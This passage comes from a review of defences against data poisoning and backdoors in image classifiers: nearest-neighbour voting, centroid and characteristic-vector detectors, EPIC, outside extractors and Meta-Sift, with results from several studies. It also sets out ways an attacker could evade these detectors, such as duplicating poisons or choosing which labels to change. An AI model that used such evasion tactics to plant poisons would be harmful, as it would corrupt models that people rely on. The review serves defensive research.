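In both experiments, a network trained on clean data produced the features. This is a natural assumption in transfer learning, provided the pretrained network hasn't been poisoned too. But poisons can move back to their own class once a network trains on them, so the 799 of 800 result in the feature-collision experiment applies to their positions before that training.

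Excluding attacks that failed without a defence could also have raised recall, since those attacks may have failed because their poisons never got close to the target. A later test by Aghakhani and colleagues included failed attacks and used the same kind of training set. With k at 10 or more, Deep k-NN still removed 99% of the poisons when Convex Polytope used five poisons. Counting only successful attacks therefore doesn't explain the high recall, at least in this setting.

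These early results covered only one dataset and attacks not designed to evade the detector. Han and colleagues later measured much lower recall for Deep k-NN on CIFAR-10, with k set to the class size.

### How large should k be?

In the later version of their paper, Gupta and colleagues recommend a k between one and two times the number of images in each class. The voting rule shows why this range is sensible. If each class has N images and k = N, then k is greater than 2n as long as fewer than half the images in the base class are poisoned. If k = 2N, the condition holds unless the whole class is poisoned. The defender can therefore choose k without knowing the number of poisons.

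With a large k, the result depends on class sizes. Suppose every class has 50 images and k = 100. In the worst case, the ships are the closest class to the poison after the frogs, so its neighbourhood contains all 50 frogs, the 49 other ships and one image from another class. The frogs win by one vote. If the training set has only 35 frogs, the ships can win by 49 to 35, and the poison stays in the training set even though the frogs are closer.

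Gupta and colleagues tested this with k = 100 by reducing the number of frog images while keeping every other class at full size. Deep k-NN became less successful once the frog class fell below 70% the size of the others. It didn't decline sooner, perhaps because the remaining votes in a real neighbourhood are usually split among several other classes.

Their remedy is to copy the images in each small class until it matches the largest. If there are ten frogs and 50 images in every other class, the defender includes each frog five times, which gives the frogs 50 votes again. The defence then succeeded almost every time, however few frogs there were. Copying also improved clean accuracy by 8% when the imbalance was large.

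The improvement was smaller on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both missed poisons and wrongly deleted clean images. Copying kept that score steady as the frog class shrank but raised it only slightly. Copies add votes but no new positions, so they can't help much if the few available frogs are far from the target.

The experiment shrank only the target class. If the base class were small, copying its images would also copy the poisons and give them more votes. The copied poisons would still not outnumber the frogs, because the two classes would be the same size and the poisons could at most fill the base class. But the defender would need a larger k, because each poison's nearest neighbours would be its own copies.

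### Bullseye Polytope against the vote

Aghakhani and colleagues tested Deep k-NN and the centroid test against Convex Polytope and their own attack, Bullseye Polytope. They used the same frog-and-ship setup as the Convex Polytope experiment. The attacker did not know that the victim would use a defence. The table shows the attack success rate for different values of k.

| k | Bullseye, 5 poisons | Convex, 5 poisons | Bullseye, 10 poisons | Convex, 10 poisons |
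|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 42.5% | 37.25% | 57.75% | 51.25% |
| 1 | 20.5% | 6.75% | 49.25% | 14% |
| 3 | 11.75% | 1.5% | 38.75% | 11% |
| 8 | 1.25% | 0% | 31.25% | 3.25% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.25% | 26.5% | 2.25% |
| 18 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| 22 | 0% | 0% | 0.25% | 0% |

Bullseye Polytope stopped working when k reached about twice the number of poisons, as expected from the voting rule. With five poisons, Deep k-NN deleted an average of 4.77 at k = 8 and 4.97 at k = 10. With ten poisons, it deleted an average of 6.53 at k = 10 and 9.91 at k = 22. With 25 poisons, recall also reached 100% when k was about twice the number of poisons.

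At small values of k, Bullseye Polytope was much harder to stop than Convex Polytope, probably because its poisons lie closer to one another. With k = 1 and five poisons, its success rate was three times as high. When k = 1, a poison survives only if its nearest neighbour is labelled "ship", as was the case for 36% of Bullseye poisons and 14% of Convex poisons. That neighbour is probably another poison, since few genuine ships are likely to lie near a frog.

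Deep k-NN missed a few Convex poisons at every value of k. It deleted an average of 9.61 of the ten poisons per attack at k = 18 and no more at k = 22. This fits the geometry of the attack, which allows some corners of the polytope to lie among genuine ships. The attack success rate was still zero with the missed poisons left in the training set.

Very small values of k did not reduce the number of clean images deleted. With five Bullseye poisons, Deep k-NN deleted about 33 clean images at k = 1 and 21 at k = 10. It is also slightly less likely to delete an image when k is even, because ties are possible. The number of Bullseye poisons deleted fell from 3.18 at k = 1 to 2.42 at k = 2.

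The 21 clean images deleted were 4.3% of the clean training data, the same share that Gupta and colleagues lost in their own experiment. Only about one in five deleted images was a poison. With ten poisons, the proportion rose to about a third, but only because there were more poisons to find. The number of clean images lost hardly changed. Aghakhani and colleagues consider this low precision the main weakness of Deep k-NN in the cases where it works.

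### Bullseye Polytope against the centroid test

The centroid test also stopped five poisons, but it had to delete 50 images, nearly twice as many as Deep k-NN. With ten poisons, deleting 50 images left Bullseye Polytope with a success rate of 37.5%. All five of the ships deleted at that point were poisons, but the test had to delete about 100 images, a fifth of the training set, to bring the success rate close to zero.

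With 25 poisons, deleting more images no longer helped much. The centroid test removed 40% of the training set but reduced the attack success rate only from 75% to 70%. Aghakhani and colleagues explain that the surviving poisons have more influence when fewer clean images remain.

The position of the class average probably contributed too. Half of the 50 ships were now poisons, enough to pull the average midway between the two groups. In the smaller attacks, poisons made up only 10% or 20% of the class.

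### When the poisons outnumber the frogs

A larger k can't help Deep k-NN if there are too few frogs to outvote the poisons. With 25 poisons and only 20 frogs, each poison can have 24 other poisons among its neighbours but at most 20 frogs, and raising k further adds only images of other classes. The defender therefore needs at least as many frogs as poisons, as well as a k greater than twice the number of poisons. Aghakhani and colleagues found that when the poisons outnumbered the images in the target's class, most of the poisons passed the test and the attack still worked.

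Copying examples from the minority class might fix this failure. If the defender copied the 20 frog images until their class was as large as the others, the frog class could have 50 votes. Aghakhani and colleagues did not test this.

Copying would not help if the target belongs to none of the training classes. For example, an attacker might want a model to label a picture of a flower "ship" when the training set has no flower class. The images around the flower then come from several classes, and there may be no class with enough votes to beat the poisons. Gupta and colleagues considered such a divided vote possible but did not observe it.

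Aghakhani and colleagues tested the nearest-neighbour defence with ten flower pictures as targets. With k = 50, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time, whereas the same k stopped it completely when the target was a CIFAR-10 image. Stopping the attack on flowers required a k above 150, more than three times the class size and well outside the recommended range. At that setting, the defender deleted more than 70 of the 500 training images, including 45 clean ones.

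An attacker who expects a nearest-neighbour vote can also add poisons next to the existing ones, so that each has more neighbours with its own label. Aghakhani and colleagues pointed out this option but did not design an attack that uses it. The Bullseye results show how well the vote works against a stronger attack, but not against one designed to defeat it.

### Starting from the misclassified picture

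If someone has noticed the misclassified target, a defender can use it to search for the poisons without a vote among neighbours. In *PIFC-CLD*, Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues (2026) take all the training images that carry the wrong label the model gave the target, split them into two clusters with k-means, and treat the cluster whose centre is closer to the target as poisoned. They report 99% precision and 95% recall against Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10.

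In the paper's overview, the method picks the cluster closer to the target, as described here, but in the detailed version it picks the one farther away. Only the closer cluster makes sense for poisons that surround the target. The method also needs the poisons to form one of the two clusters, which is less likely when a class of thousands contains only a few of them. Because it starts with the target, a defender can use it to investigate an attack that has already worked, but not to clean a training set beforehand.

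## Do earlier layers or gradients separate poisons better?

Nearest-neighbour checks use only the last feature layer, but some poisons lie among the target class only in earlier layers, as in one of Huang and colleagues' MetaPoison attacks. De Gaspari and colleagues therefore built a detector that compares pictures at many depths of the network. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) introduced EPIC, which compares the gradients that the training pictures produce.

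### Means and variances at every depth

An image network's convolutional layers turn a picture into a stack of grids called channels. Each channel records how strongly one learned pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, appears in each part of the picture. Many networks also have batch-normalisation layers, which rescale every channel using its mean and variance. De Gaspari and colleagues record each channel's mean and variance at every batch-normalisation layer and call the full list the picture's characteristic vector.

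Suppose a channel has only four activations, which are 0, 0, 0 and 8 in one picture and all 2 in another. The mean is 2 for both pictures, but the variances are 12 and 0, so the vector distinguishes a pattern that is strong in one place from one that is weak everywhere. It does not record where in the picture the pattern appears.

The detector has four steps:

1. For each class, compute the mean and variance of every channel over all pictures with that label. This gives the class centroid.
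2. Compute the characteristic vector of each training picture.
3. Measure the distance from each picture to the centroid of every class.
4. Delete the picture if the nearest centroid belongs to a class other than its label.

The distance between a picture x and a class y adds up the differences at all the layers:

d(x, y) = Σᵢ γᵢ [β c(μᵢ(x), μᵢ(y)) + (1 − β) c(σᵢ²(x), σᵢ²(y))]

Here μᵢ and σᵢ² list the channel means and variances at layer i, and c is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists. The weight of layer i is γᵢ, and β sets the weight of the means relative to the variances. The defender doesn't have to guess how many poisons there are. The ship centroid includes any poisoned ships, because the defender can't yet tell them from clean ones.

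### Leaving the ships or approaching the frogs

Spectral signatures and the centroid test flag pictures that have moved away from their own class. A picture of a ship can move away from the other ships in many directions, most of which don't bring it closer to the frogs. De Gaspari and colleagues instead look for pictures that have moved closer to another class than to their own.

The difference matters most when there are many poisons. Put the average clean ship at 0 on a line, the average frog at 1 and the poisons at a. If a share p of the pictures labelled "ship" are poisons, the ship centroid lies at pa. The poisons are then a(1 − p) from the ship centroid and 1 − a from the frog centroid, so the detector deletes them when

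1 − a < a(1 − p), which means a > 1/(2 − p).

The poisons need to have moved just over half of the way to the frogs when p = 10%, and 70% of the way when p = 58%. A clean ship at 0 is always closer to the ship centroid than to the frogs, so the detector keeps it. But once p passes 50%, clean ships are farther from the ship centroid than the poisons are, so a test that deletes the most distant pictures would delete the clean ships first. The real detector compares angles in many dimensions, but the same reasoning applies.

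Poisons' movement towards the target class is better understood as a common side effect of these attacks than as a requirement. De Gaspari and colleagues argue that every successful attack has to push its poisons towards that class at all depths, but a polytope can enclose the target while some of its corners lie among genuine ships, and gradient matching constrains only the sum of the poisons' gradients.

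### Results with a frozen extractor

De Gaspari and colleagues trained extractors on 4,800 CIFAR-10 pictures per class, froze them, and trained a new classifier on 50 other pictures per class. The poisons were ships and the targets were 30 frogs, with ε between 10 and 30. The table gives the attack success rate after filtering, with clean accuracy in brackets, averaged over four types of network. Without a defence, every attack in the test succeeded, and a classifier trained on clean data was 89.6% accurate.

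| Attack | Deep k-NN | Spectral signatures | Characteristic vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 8.4% (89.5%) | 2.9% (85.1%) | 2.9% (89.6%) |
| Bullseye Polytope | 66.1% (87.4%) | 55.4% (67.0%) | 4.2% (89.6%) |
| Gradient matching | 47.7% (87.4%) | 66.0% (64.6%) | 4.0% (89.6%) |

Characteristic vectors worked far better against the two stronger attacks and barely reduced accuracy. Their results were also consistent across networks. Bullseye Polytope succeeded at most 6.7% of the time against them, while its success rate against Deep k-NN ranged from 30% on MobileNetV2 to 99% on ResNet-50.

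The poison budget made this a very hard test for the other two detectors. It was 14% of the dataset, or 70 poisons for a dataset of 500 pictures. The set had only 50 ships, so the attacker must have added pictures as well as altering existing ones. The poisons also outnumbered the 50 frogs, and Aghakhani and colleagues had already found that Deep k-NN fails when poisons outnumber the target class. If all 70 joined the 50 clean ships, they made up 58% of the base class, which would explain why spectral signatures lost so much accuracy. In a separate test with a range of budgets, Deep k-NN generally worked when there were few poisons.

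These results don't show that the earlier layers were responsible for the improvement. Unlike Deep k-NN, the detector uses many layers, but it also compares pictures with class averages instead of counting neighbours. With 70 poisons and 50 frogs, comparing averages alone might explain the improvement. A nearest-centroid test using only the last layer would settle this, but De Gaspari and colleagues don't report one, nor do they give the layer weights they used.

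Their plots do show a strong signal in the characteristic vectors. In this experiment, 200 poisons and 200 clean ships overlapped little in their distances from the ship centroid. Most of the poisons that overlapped did no harm when left in the training set. The harmful poisons lay almost exactly where the frogs did.

The detector worked about as well when the extractor was pretrained on a different dataset. De Gaspari and colleagues pretrained one on CINIC-10, a larger dataset that combines CIFAR-10 images with downsized ImageNet images, and then trained the classifier on CIFAR-10. After filtering, feature collision never succeeded, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 4.4% of the time, and gradient matching succeeded 2.2% of the time. Accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of a classifier trained on clean data.

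The method requires a pretrained extractor, and De Gaspari and colleagues leave training from scratch to future work. This limits how far the gradient-matching result generalises. With a frozen extractor, an attacker trying to match the frog's gradient has a reason to move ships towards the frogs in feature space. That reason may be much weaker when the victim trains every layer, the setting where gradient matching is most useful. The tests also cover only one pair of classes and include no attacker who tries to evade the detector. An attacker who knows the extractor could try to do so by adding the characteristic-vector distance to the loss they minimise when crafting the poisons.

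### How many poisons does an attack need?

EPIC can be used when training from scratch, and its design relies on the claim that most poisons in that setting are unnecessary. Yang and colleagues call a group of poisons effective if the attack succeeds with that group alone and fails without it. They searched combinations of 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 for the smallest effective group. About 8% of the poisons (40 of the 500) were effective when the victim trained from scratch on gradient-matching poisons, compared with about 90% when the victim used transfer learning and the poisons came from Bullseye Polytope.

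They explain the difference by the size of the gradient that each poison has to match. In training from scratch, the gradient covers millions of weights, and few pictures have a suitable change within ε. With a frozen ResNet-18, only the output layer trains. It has 512 inputs and ten outputs, so the gradient covers about 5,000 weights, and most pictures have a suitable change.

Later work from the same group supports part of this account. In *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022) varied a picture's pixels and measured how well its gradient matched the target's. The match was good only in a few narrow regions, and they report that some pictures have no such region within ε.

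The 8% and 90% figures are less certain than the explanation. 500 poisons have 2⁵⁰⁰ possible subsets, so the search can't have been exhaustive, and Yang and colleagues don't describe how they chose which subsets to try. The two figures also come from different attacks, so the training method may not explain the whole difference between them. Poisons can probably substitute for one another to some extent. Geiping and colleagues' ImageNet attack still worked after they deleted half of the training data at random, which would be surprising if the attack depended on one irreplaceable subset.

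The high share in transfer learning fits some later measurements. In Han and colleagues' tests at ε = 8, Deep k-NN removed only about 65 of 500 Bullseye poisons on average, but the attack success rate fell from 100% to 20%. We would expect this if the attack needed nearly all of its poisons.

### Why effective poisons might stand alone

A defender can treat each training picture's gradient as a point in gradient space. Yang and colleagues argue that an effective poison's gradient starts out like an ordinary ship's and moves during training towards that of the frog labelled "ship". Each effective poison starts from a different ship and takes a different path, so on the way it has few neighbours among the ships or the other effective poisons. Ineffective poisons never move far and stay in large groups within their own class.

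Their measurements during training fit this account. The effective poisons' gradients became more like the target's, but after a few epochs they also became very different from one another. They did so before the model started to misclassify the target, which gives a defender time to remove the poisons.

Poison gradients can approach the same target gradient and remain far apart from each other, but only if the matches are loose. In the two-poison example of gradient matching, each poison's gradient is 45 degrees from the target's and 90 degrees from the other poison's. If each poison's gradient were within 18 degrees of the target's, no two could be more than 36 degrees apart. An attacker who matched the gradient closely enough would therefore produce a cluster, which EPIC is not designed to find.

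An isolated gradient also need not be a large one. Yang and colleagues tried deleting the pictures with the highest loss or the lowest confidence, but both rules removed more clean pictures than deleting those with isolated gradients did, and missed many effective poisons.

Earlier research had emphasized gradient size more. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, found that poisons had larger gradients than clean pictures and often pushed the weights in a different direction. But they measured this on pictures of dresses with coats blended into them and pictures with a white patch and the label "coat". These conflict with the clean data much more obviously than a slightly altered ship does. For the patched pictures, the difference had nearly disappeared by the end of training.

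Hong and colleagues proposed limiting the size of every gradient and adding noise, instead of deleting pictures. When Yang and colleagues tested this defense against gradient matching, it cut the attack success rate from 45% to 2%, but clean accuracy fell from 95% to 81%.

### How EPIC finds isolated pictures

EPIC runs while the model trains:

1. Train on all the pictures for a warm-up period of K epochs.
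2. In each class, choose a fixed number of medoids, which are pictures that best represent the others in gradient space.
3. Assign every picture to the nearest medoid in its class.
4. Delete each medoid that has no picture assigned to it except itself.
5. Train for T more epochs on the remaining pictures, then repeat from step 2.

The medoids are the set S, of a fixed size, that minimises

Σᵢ minⱼ∈S ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖

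where gᵢ is the gradient of picture i. Finding the best set exactly would take too long, so EPIC adds one medoid at a time, always choosing the one that helps most. For an equivalent objective that rewards closeness, this procedure is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible score.

Suppose a class has six pictures whose gradients are single numbers: 0, 0.1, 0.2, 5, 5.4 and 9. The best three medoids are 0.1, either 5 or 5.4, and 9. Only the picture at 9 is alone in its cluster, so EPIC deletes it. With four medoids, 5 and 5.4 both become medoids, and EPIC deletes those two pictures as well. Using more medoids catches more isolated pictures but also breaks up small groups of clean ones. Yang and colleagues set the number of medoids to 10%, 20% or 30% of the training set and call these versions EPIC-0.1, EPIC-0.2 and EPIC-0.3.

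Comparing millions of numbers for every pair of pictures would be too slow, so EPIC uses the gradient with respect to the input of the last layer:

Wᵀ(q − y)

W contains the output layer's weights, and q − y is the difference between the network's probabilities and the label, as in the output-layer gradient. Pictures of ships that the network classifies correctly and confidently cluster near zero, and the isolated pictures are those on which it makes an unusual error. Two pictures that are close by this measure have similar full gradients, but two that are far apart may too, so EPIC can delete a picture that wouldn't be isolated in the full gradient space.

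An attacker might be able to exploit the rule about lone medoids. Yang and colleagues say this would require crafting effective poisons with similar gradients throughout training, which they expect to take a lot of computation and weaken the attack, though they didn't test this. They also argue that starting from similar pictures wouldn't be enough. But an attacker who can add pictures to the dataset could upload each poison twice. The two copies would have nearly the same gradient, so one would be assigned to the other and neither would be a lone medoid.

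### What the theorem guarantees

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about the effect of deleting pictures on training. It assumes that the training loss L satisfies ½‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μL(θ) for some positive μ, which means that the gradient can't be small while the loss is still large. Let η be the learning rate, G the largest length the gradient reaches, and ρ the most that deleting pictures changes its length. After t steps, the loss is at most

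(1 − ημ)ᵗ L(θ₀) + ρ(2G − ρ)/(2μ)

The left-hand term shrinks towards zero as training continues. The right-hand term is a floor that depends on how much the deletions matter, and it is zero when ρ is zero.

The proof has a gap, because ρ measures only the change in the gradient's length. If the full gradient is (1, 0) and the gradient on the remaining pictures is (−1, 0), the lengths are equal and ρ is zero, yet each step raises the full loss. If ρ is instead the length of the difference between the two gradients, and the steps are small enough, a standard argument closes the gap and the floor becomes ρ²/(2μ).

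Even the corrected theorem doesn't show whether EPIC removes the poisons. L is the loss on the whole original training set, poisons included, so the theorem guarantees only that the model will still fit that set fairly well. This guarantee is useful only when ρ is small. Yang and colleagues found that the pictures EPIC kept had a gradient closer to the full one than random subsets of the same size did, but being closer than random doesn't make the difference small when EPIC deletes a large part of the data.

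### The original results

Yang and colleagues tested EPIC on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons, mostly at ε = 8. They used ε = 16 for Sleeper Agent, and for feature collision they penalized pixel changes instead of setting a fixed limit.

| Attack | What the victim trained | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Every layer, from scratch | 45% → 1% | 95.0% → 90.3% |
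| Sleeper Agent | Every layer, from scratch | 79% → 12% | 94.4% → 88.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Output layer only | 86% → 1% | 94.7% → 94.8% |
| Feature collision | Output layer only | 40% → 0% | 94.7% → 94.8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Every layer, from a pretrained network | 80% → 0% | 92.2% → 92.4% |

EPIC also did better than older detectors against gradient matching. EPIC-0.1 reduced the attack's success rate to 2.3% with 92.5% accuracy, while spectral signatures left it at 10% with 93.0% accuracy. In a shorter training run, Deep k-NN reduced the success rate only from 25% to 21%. EPIC added about half an hour to a 78-minute training run.

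Even in these results, EPIC substantially reduces the accuracy of models trained from scratch, by between 2.5 percentage points (EPIC-0.1) and 7.9 (EPIC-0.3). EPIC deletes pictures repeatedly, so small deletions add up. In a 200-epoch run with a ten-epoch warm-up and a deletion every ten epochs, removing only 2.5% of the remaining pictures each time would remove 38% in total.

### What EPIC cost in later tests

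In De Gaspari and colleagues' tests, EPIC stopped every attack, but clean accuracy fell from 89% to between 70% and 74% with the 0.1 and 0.2 settings. With the 0.3 setting, clean accuracy fell to between 16% and 33%, and 16% is barely better than guessing among ten classes.

Yang and colleagues probably saw no such loss in transfer learning because their training set was larger. They trained the new classifier on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, or 5,000 per class, while De Gaspari and colleagues used 50 per class. Yang and colleagues ran a deletion step after every epoch. Deleting one picture per class each time would remove only 1% of a class of 5,000 in 50 epochs, but it would empty a class of 50. Their extractor had also been trained on the same pictures, which De Gaspari and colleagues call an atypical form of transfer learning. Such a network makes few errors on clean pictures, so the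 gradients of those pictures cluster tightly and the poisons stand out.

Han and colleagues' results support this explanation. They also trained the classifier on 50,000 pictures, and EPIC deleted about 9,200 of them without reducing accuracy. It caught an average of 374 to 481 of the 500 poisons, depending on the attack and ε.

When the network was trained from scratch, EPIC deleted two fifths of the dataset but only 57 to 60 of the 500 gradient-matching poisons. Deleting the same number of pictures at random would have caught about 200. So EPIC kept poisons more often than clean pictures, yet the attack success rate fell from 75–100% to 5–10%. If only about 40 poisons are effective, the ones EPIC deleted may have included most of them. Alternatively, training on fewer pictures may have weakened the attack. Han and colleagues could have distinguished these explanations by deleting as many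 poisons and as many clean pictures as EPIC did, but choosing them at random. They don't report such a test.

The accuracy in those tests, about 88%, lies between Yang and colleagues' own results for EPIC-0.2 and EPIC-0.3, so the two studies roughly agree on how much EPIC lowers accuracy when networks are trained from scratch. Their results for attack success differ on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small pictures in 200 classes. Both studies used Bullseye Polytope to attack VGG networks trained from scratch. In Yang and colleagues' ten trials, EPIC reduced the attack's success rate from 40% to 0%. Han and colleagues ran 20 trials and found no improvement on the undefended rate of 30%. EPIC deleted 40% of the pictures in their trials but only 35% of the poisons, slightly fewer than random deletion would have removed.

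Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025), in *PUREVQ-GAN*, also got worse results from EPIC. Gradient matching still succeeded 10% of the time, and accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. When the victim fine-tuned a pretrained network, EPIC reduced Bullseye Polytope's success rate only from 46% to 42%, whereas Yang and colleagues had stopped every attack in that setting. These figures deserve less weight because Branch and colleagues were promoting a rival defence and cited an unrelated paper with the same acronym as their reference for EPIC.

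### Which clean pictures does EPIC delete?

A defense can delete rare but genuine pictures with little effect on overall accuracy. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested EPIC on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. Water birds on land make up only 1.2% of the training set. EPIC deleted them at about the same rate as the poisons and eventually removed nearly all of both. It deleted far fewer of the common combinations.

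To measure the harm, they compared ordinary EPIC with a version that could not delete rare pictures. Across three attacks on Waterbirds and one on CelebA, a collection of faces, accuracy on the worst-classified group was 3.2 to 14.3 percentage points lower with ordinary EPIC. Overall accuracy stayed at about 94% or 95%. In the gradient-matching test on Waterbirds, protecting the rare pictures raised the worst group's accuracy from 43.5% to 50.2% and left the attack success rate unchanged at 13.3%. The attacker in that test had made the poisons from the rare pictures, so the two were bound to resemble each other somewhat. But EPIC also deleted the rare pictures when the attackers had made mislabelled poisons from common ones. A network that has learned to associate water birds with water makes unusual errors on a picture of a water bird in a field, so the picture's gradient can be isolated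 even without an attack.

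## How much do outside features and a few checked examples help?

A defender who has only the suspect training set must judge each image against others that may also be poisoned. A feature extractor that the poisons have never influenced could make this easier, and so could a small set of training images that someone has checked.

### One detector in four feature spaces

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured how much the extractor matters by keeping each detector fixed and changing only its input features. They used FLIP, an earlier attack by other researchers that changes training labels but not images. Changing 1,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels made a network classify 99.7% of trucks as deer when the attacker added a faint wave pattern to the picture.

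The features came from four networks: a ResNet-32 trained on the altered labels, two versions of DINOv2 (a public image network trained without labels), and a ResNet-32 trained on the correct labels. The last served only as a control, since a defender who had the correct labels would have nothing to check.

One of the detectors counts how many of an image's 20 nearest neighbours have a different label. Another compares each image with the average position of every class, after leaving out the 20% of each class's images farthest from that class's average. Both rank the images from most to least suspicious. At each poison in a ranking, we can calculate the share of images up to and including it that are poisons. The ranking's average precision is the mean of those shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.03 here.

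| Detector and attack | Network trained on altered labels | Smaller DINOv2 | Network trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours, truck to deer | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Neighbours, dog to cat | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| Class averages, truck to deer | 0.27 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Class averages, dog to cat | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

Switching to DINOv2 raised average precision by about 0.7 for the class-average detector and by 0.30 to 0.35 for the neighbour count. The control network had the same architecture as the poisoned network and was trained on the same images, so the labels must explain why the poisoned network did so badly. A network that has learned to label certain trucks "deer" places them near the deer, where their labels no longer look wrong.

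The better rankings also led to safer models. After Dey and Islam deleted the roughly 3,000 most suspicious images and retrained, the truck attack succeeded 0.2% of the time. The dog attack's success rate fell from 94.7% to 24.3%, still well above the 6% of triggered dogs that a network trained on correct labels mistakes for cats.

Outside features don't suit every detector. Activation clustering relies on poisons forming a separate group in the features of a network that has learned the trigger. Among images labeled "cat", some of them falsely, the method ranked a random poison as more suspicious than a random clean image 90% of the time when it used the poisoned network's features. With DINOv2's features, it did so only 12% of the time, far worse than guessing.

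An attacker who knows the detector can also evade it by choosing which labels to change. When the attacker in the dog test avoided images that the class-average detector would flag, that detector caught only 1.4% of the changed labels. The neighbour count, which had previously ranked poisons less well, caught 58.5%.

### Why the gain may not carry over

FLIP poisons are ordinary photographs with false labels. DINOv2 places a photograph of a dog among other dogs, so a label-consistency check can flag the label "cat". But a clean-label poison that looks like a ship is also labeled "ship", so if an outside extractor places it among other ships, as a person would, the check will not flag it.

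A feature collision made for one network may also be absent from another. Bullseye Polytope has a low success rate against extractors the attacker didn't know, which suggests that its poisons often fail to surround the target in those extractors' feature spaces. Detection with an outside extractor could therefore miss a feature-collision poison that would be detectable in the attacked extractor's features. Dey and Islam tested only label changes, so their results don't show whether this happens.

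A defence built on CLIP, another public network, has the same difficulty. CLIP is trained on pairs of images and captions and can sort pictures into named classes without further training. In *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use it to find mislabelled poisons by flagging images whose labels CLIP assigns a low probability. For clean-label backdoors, they instead flag images that the suspect network itself fits unusually well after five epochs, on the theory that a trigger makes an image easy to learn.

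CLIP still helped to repair the network afterwards. The defence reduced the success rates of three clean-label backdoors from above 93% to 0.1% or less, but without CLIP's guidance during retraining, clean-label backdoors still succeeded 93.8% of the time. These attacks were large, with a poison rate of 50%, which must mean half of one class because the poisons were correctly labelled. The tests did not include triggerless poisons, which have no trigger for the network to learn quickly.

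### Can people pick out the clean images?

Many defences start from a small set of images known to be clean. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) asked whether a defender could obtain such a set from poisoned data.

In one study, 48 annotators hired from three data-labelling companies inspected 16 poisoned datasets, with three annotators assigned to each. Each dataset had 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of them poisons, and used a different attack. The annotators looked at every image with its label and decided whether it was clean. They missed about 8% of poisons that had only a false label, 11% of those with both a false label and an altered image, and more than 86% of those with a correct label and an altered image.

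Later papers, including Han and colleagues' paper, cite this as a finding about 48 annotators, but the 86% comes from only 15 people, because only five of the 16 attacks used correct labels. All five were clean-label backdoors, three of them versions of Narcissus, so the study didn't measure how well people spot triggerless poisons. The images were only 32 pixels wide, and Zeng and colleagues leave the effect of resolution to future work.

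The annotators also flagged 9% of the clean images as poisoned. At that rate, someone who inspected 900 clean images and 100 correctly labelled poisons would flag about 82 clean images and at most 14 poisons, which is only slightly better than flagging images at random.

### What a few mistakes do to a trusted set

Zeng and colleagues put poisons into the trusted sets of five defences. The Frequency Detector finds poisoned images, and MNTD finds poisoned networks. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU remove backdoors from a trained network. MW-Net trains a network on data with false labels.

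| Defence | Poisons in the trusted set | What was measured | With a clean set | With the poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector | 1 of 100 | Poisons caught | 99.95% | 3.1% |
| MNTD | 10 of 1,000 | Ranking of poisoned networks above clean ones (50% is guessing) | 99.9% | 62.8% |
| I-BAU | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success rate | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success rate | 18.8% | 62.7% |
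| MW-Net | 20 of 100 | Clean accuracy | 91.2% | 81.8% |

The paper's summary describes a dramatic decline with less than 1% of the set poisoned, and Han and colleagues repeat the claim for all five defences. The measurements support it only for I-BAU, which failed at 0.8%. The Frequency Detector and MNTD failed at exactly 1%, Neural Cleanse failed at 3%, and MW-Net lost nine points of accuracy with 20% of its set mislabelled. The contaminating images were also mislabelled, so the experiments didn't test clean-label poisons. Still, one bad image in 100 was enough to ruin one defence, and people can't guarantee that they will keep out clean-label poisons they can't see.

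### Choosing clean images automatically

Existing detectors were no more reliable than people at choosing clean images. Zeng and colleagues poisoned 10% of the dog images in CIFAR-10 and used each method to select the 100 dog images that scored as cleanest. A random selection would include about ten poisons. With the poisons of Shafahi and colleagues, the selection made using spectral signatures included 13. Selecting by early training loss, the signal that the CLIP-based defence uses for clean-label backdoors, included 18 Narcissus poisons.

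Another method reconstructs a typical picture of each class from the trained network and keeps the images closest to it. All 100 of the dog images it kept were Narcissus poisons. The network had apparently learned the trigger as a feature of the dog class, so the poisoned images were the closest to its typical dog.

Meta-Sift, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, tries to divide the training set so that a network trained on one part does badly on the other. It works as follows:

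1. Train a network on all the images for one epoch.
2. In a second epoch, train a small helper network that gives each image a weight between 0 and 1, based on the loss on that image. Images with high weights count more in training, and the helper learns to give low weights to images that the main network then fits badly.
3. Repeat this with several pairs of networks, normally five.
4. Randomly crop, rotate, flip and blur every image, average its weights across the pairs, and keep the highest-weighted images of each class.

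Meta-Sift assumes that a network trained on clean images will fit poisons badly. This is plausible for a feature-collision poison, which such a network may mistake for the target class. It is less obvious for Narcissus, whose trigger makes images look more typical of their own label. But in tests of 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, including both of these, the 1,000 images that Meta-Sift selected never included a poison. This was still true when 40% of the base class was poisoned, but not at 50%.

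Zeng and colleagues also altered the poisons to make Meta-Sift rate them as clean, and it still selected none of them. The Narcissus result is weak evidence, because the alterations cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to below 10%. An ordinary mislabelled backdoor was a better test, because it still worked about 90% of the time after alteration.

Meta-Sift was designed to find a small clean set, not all the poisons. Han and colleagues used its ranking to remove poisons by deleting the 1,000 lowest-ranked images, which caught at most 105 of 500 poisons on average. A method can be very good at choosing the cleanest 2% of a dataset and still rank the rest badly.

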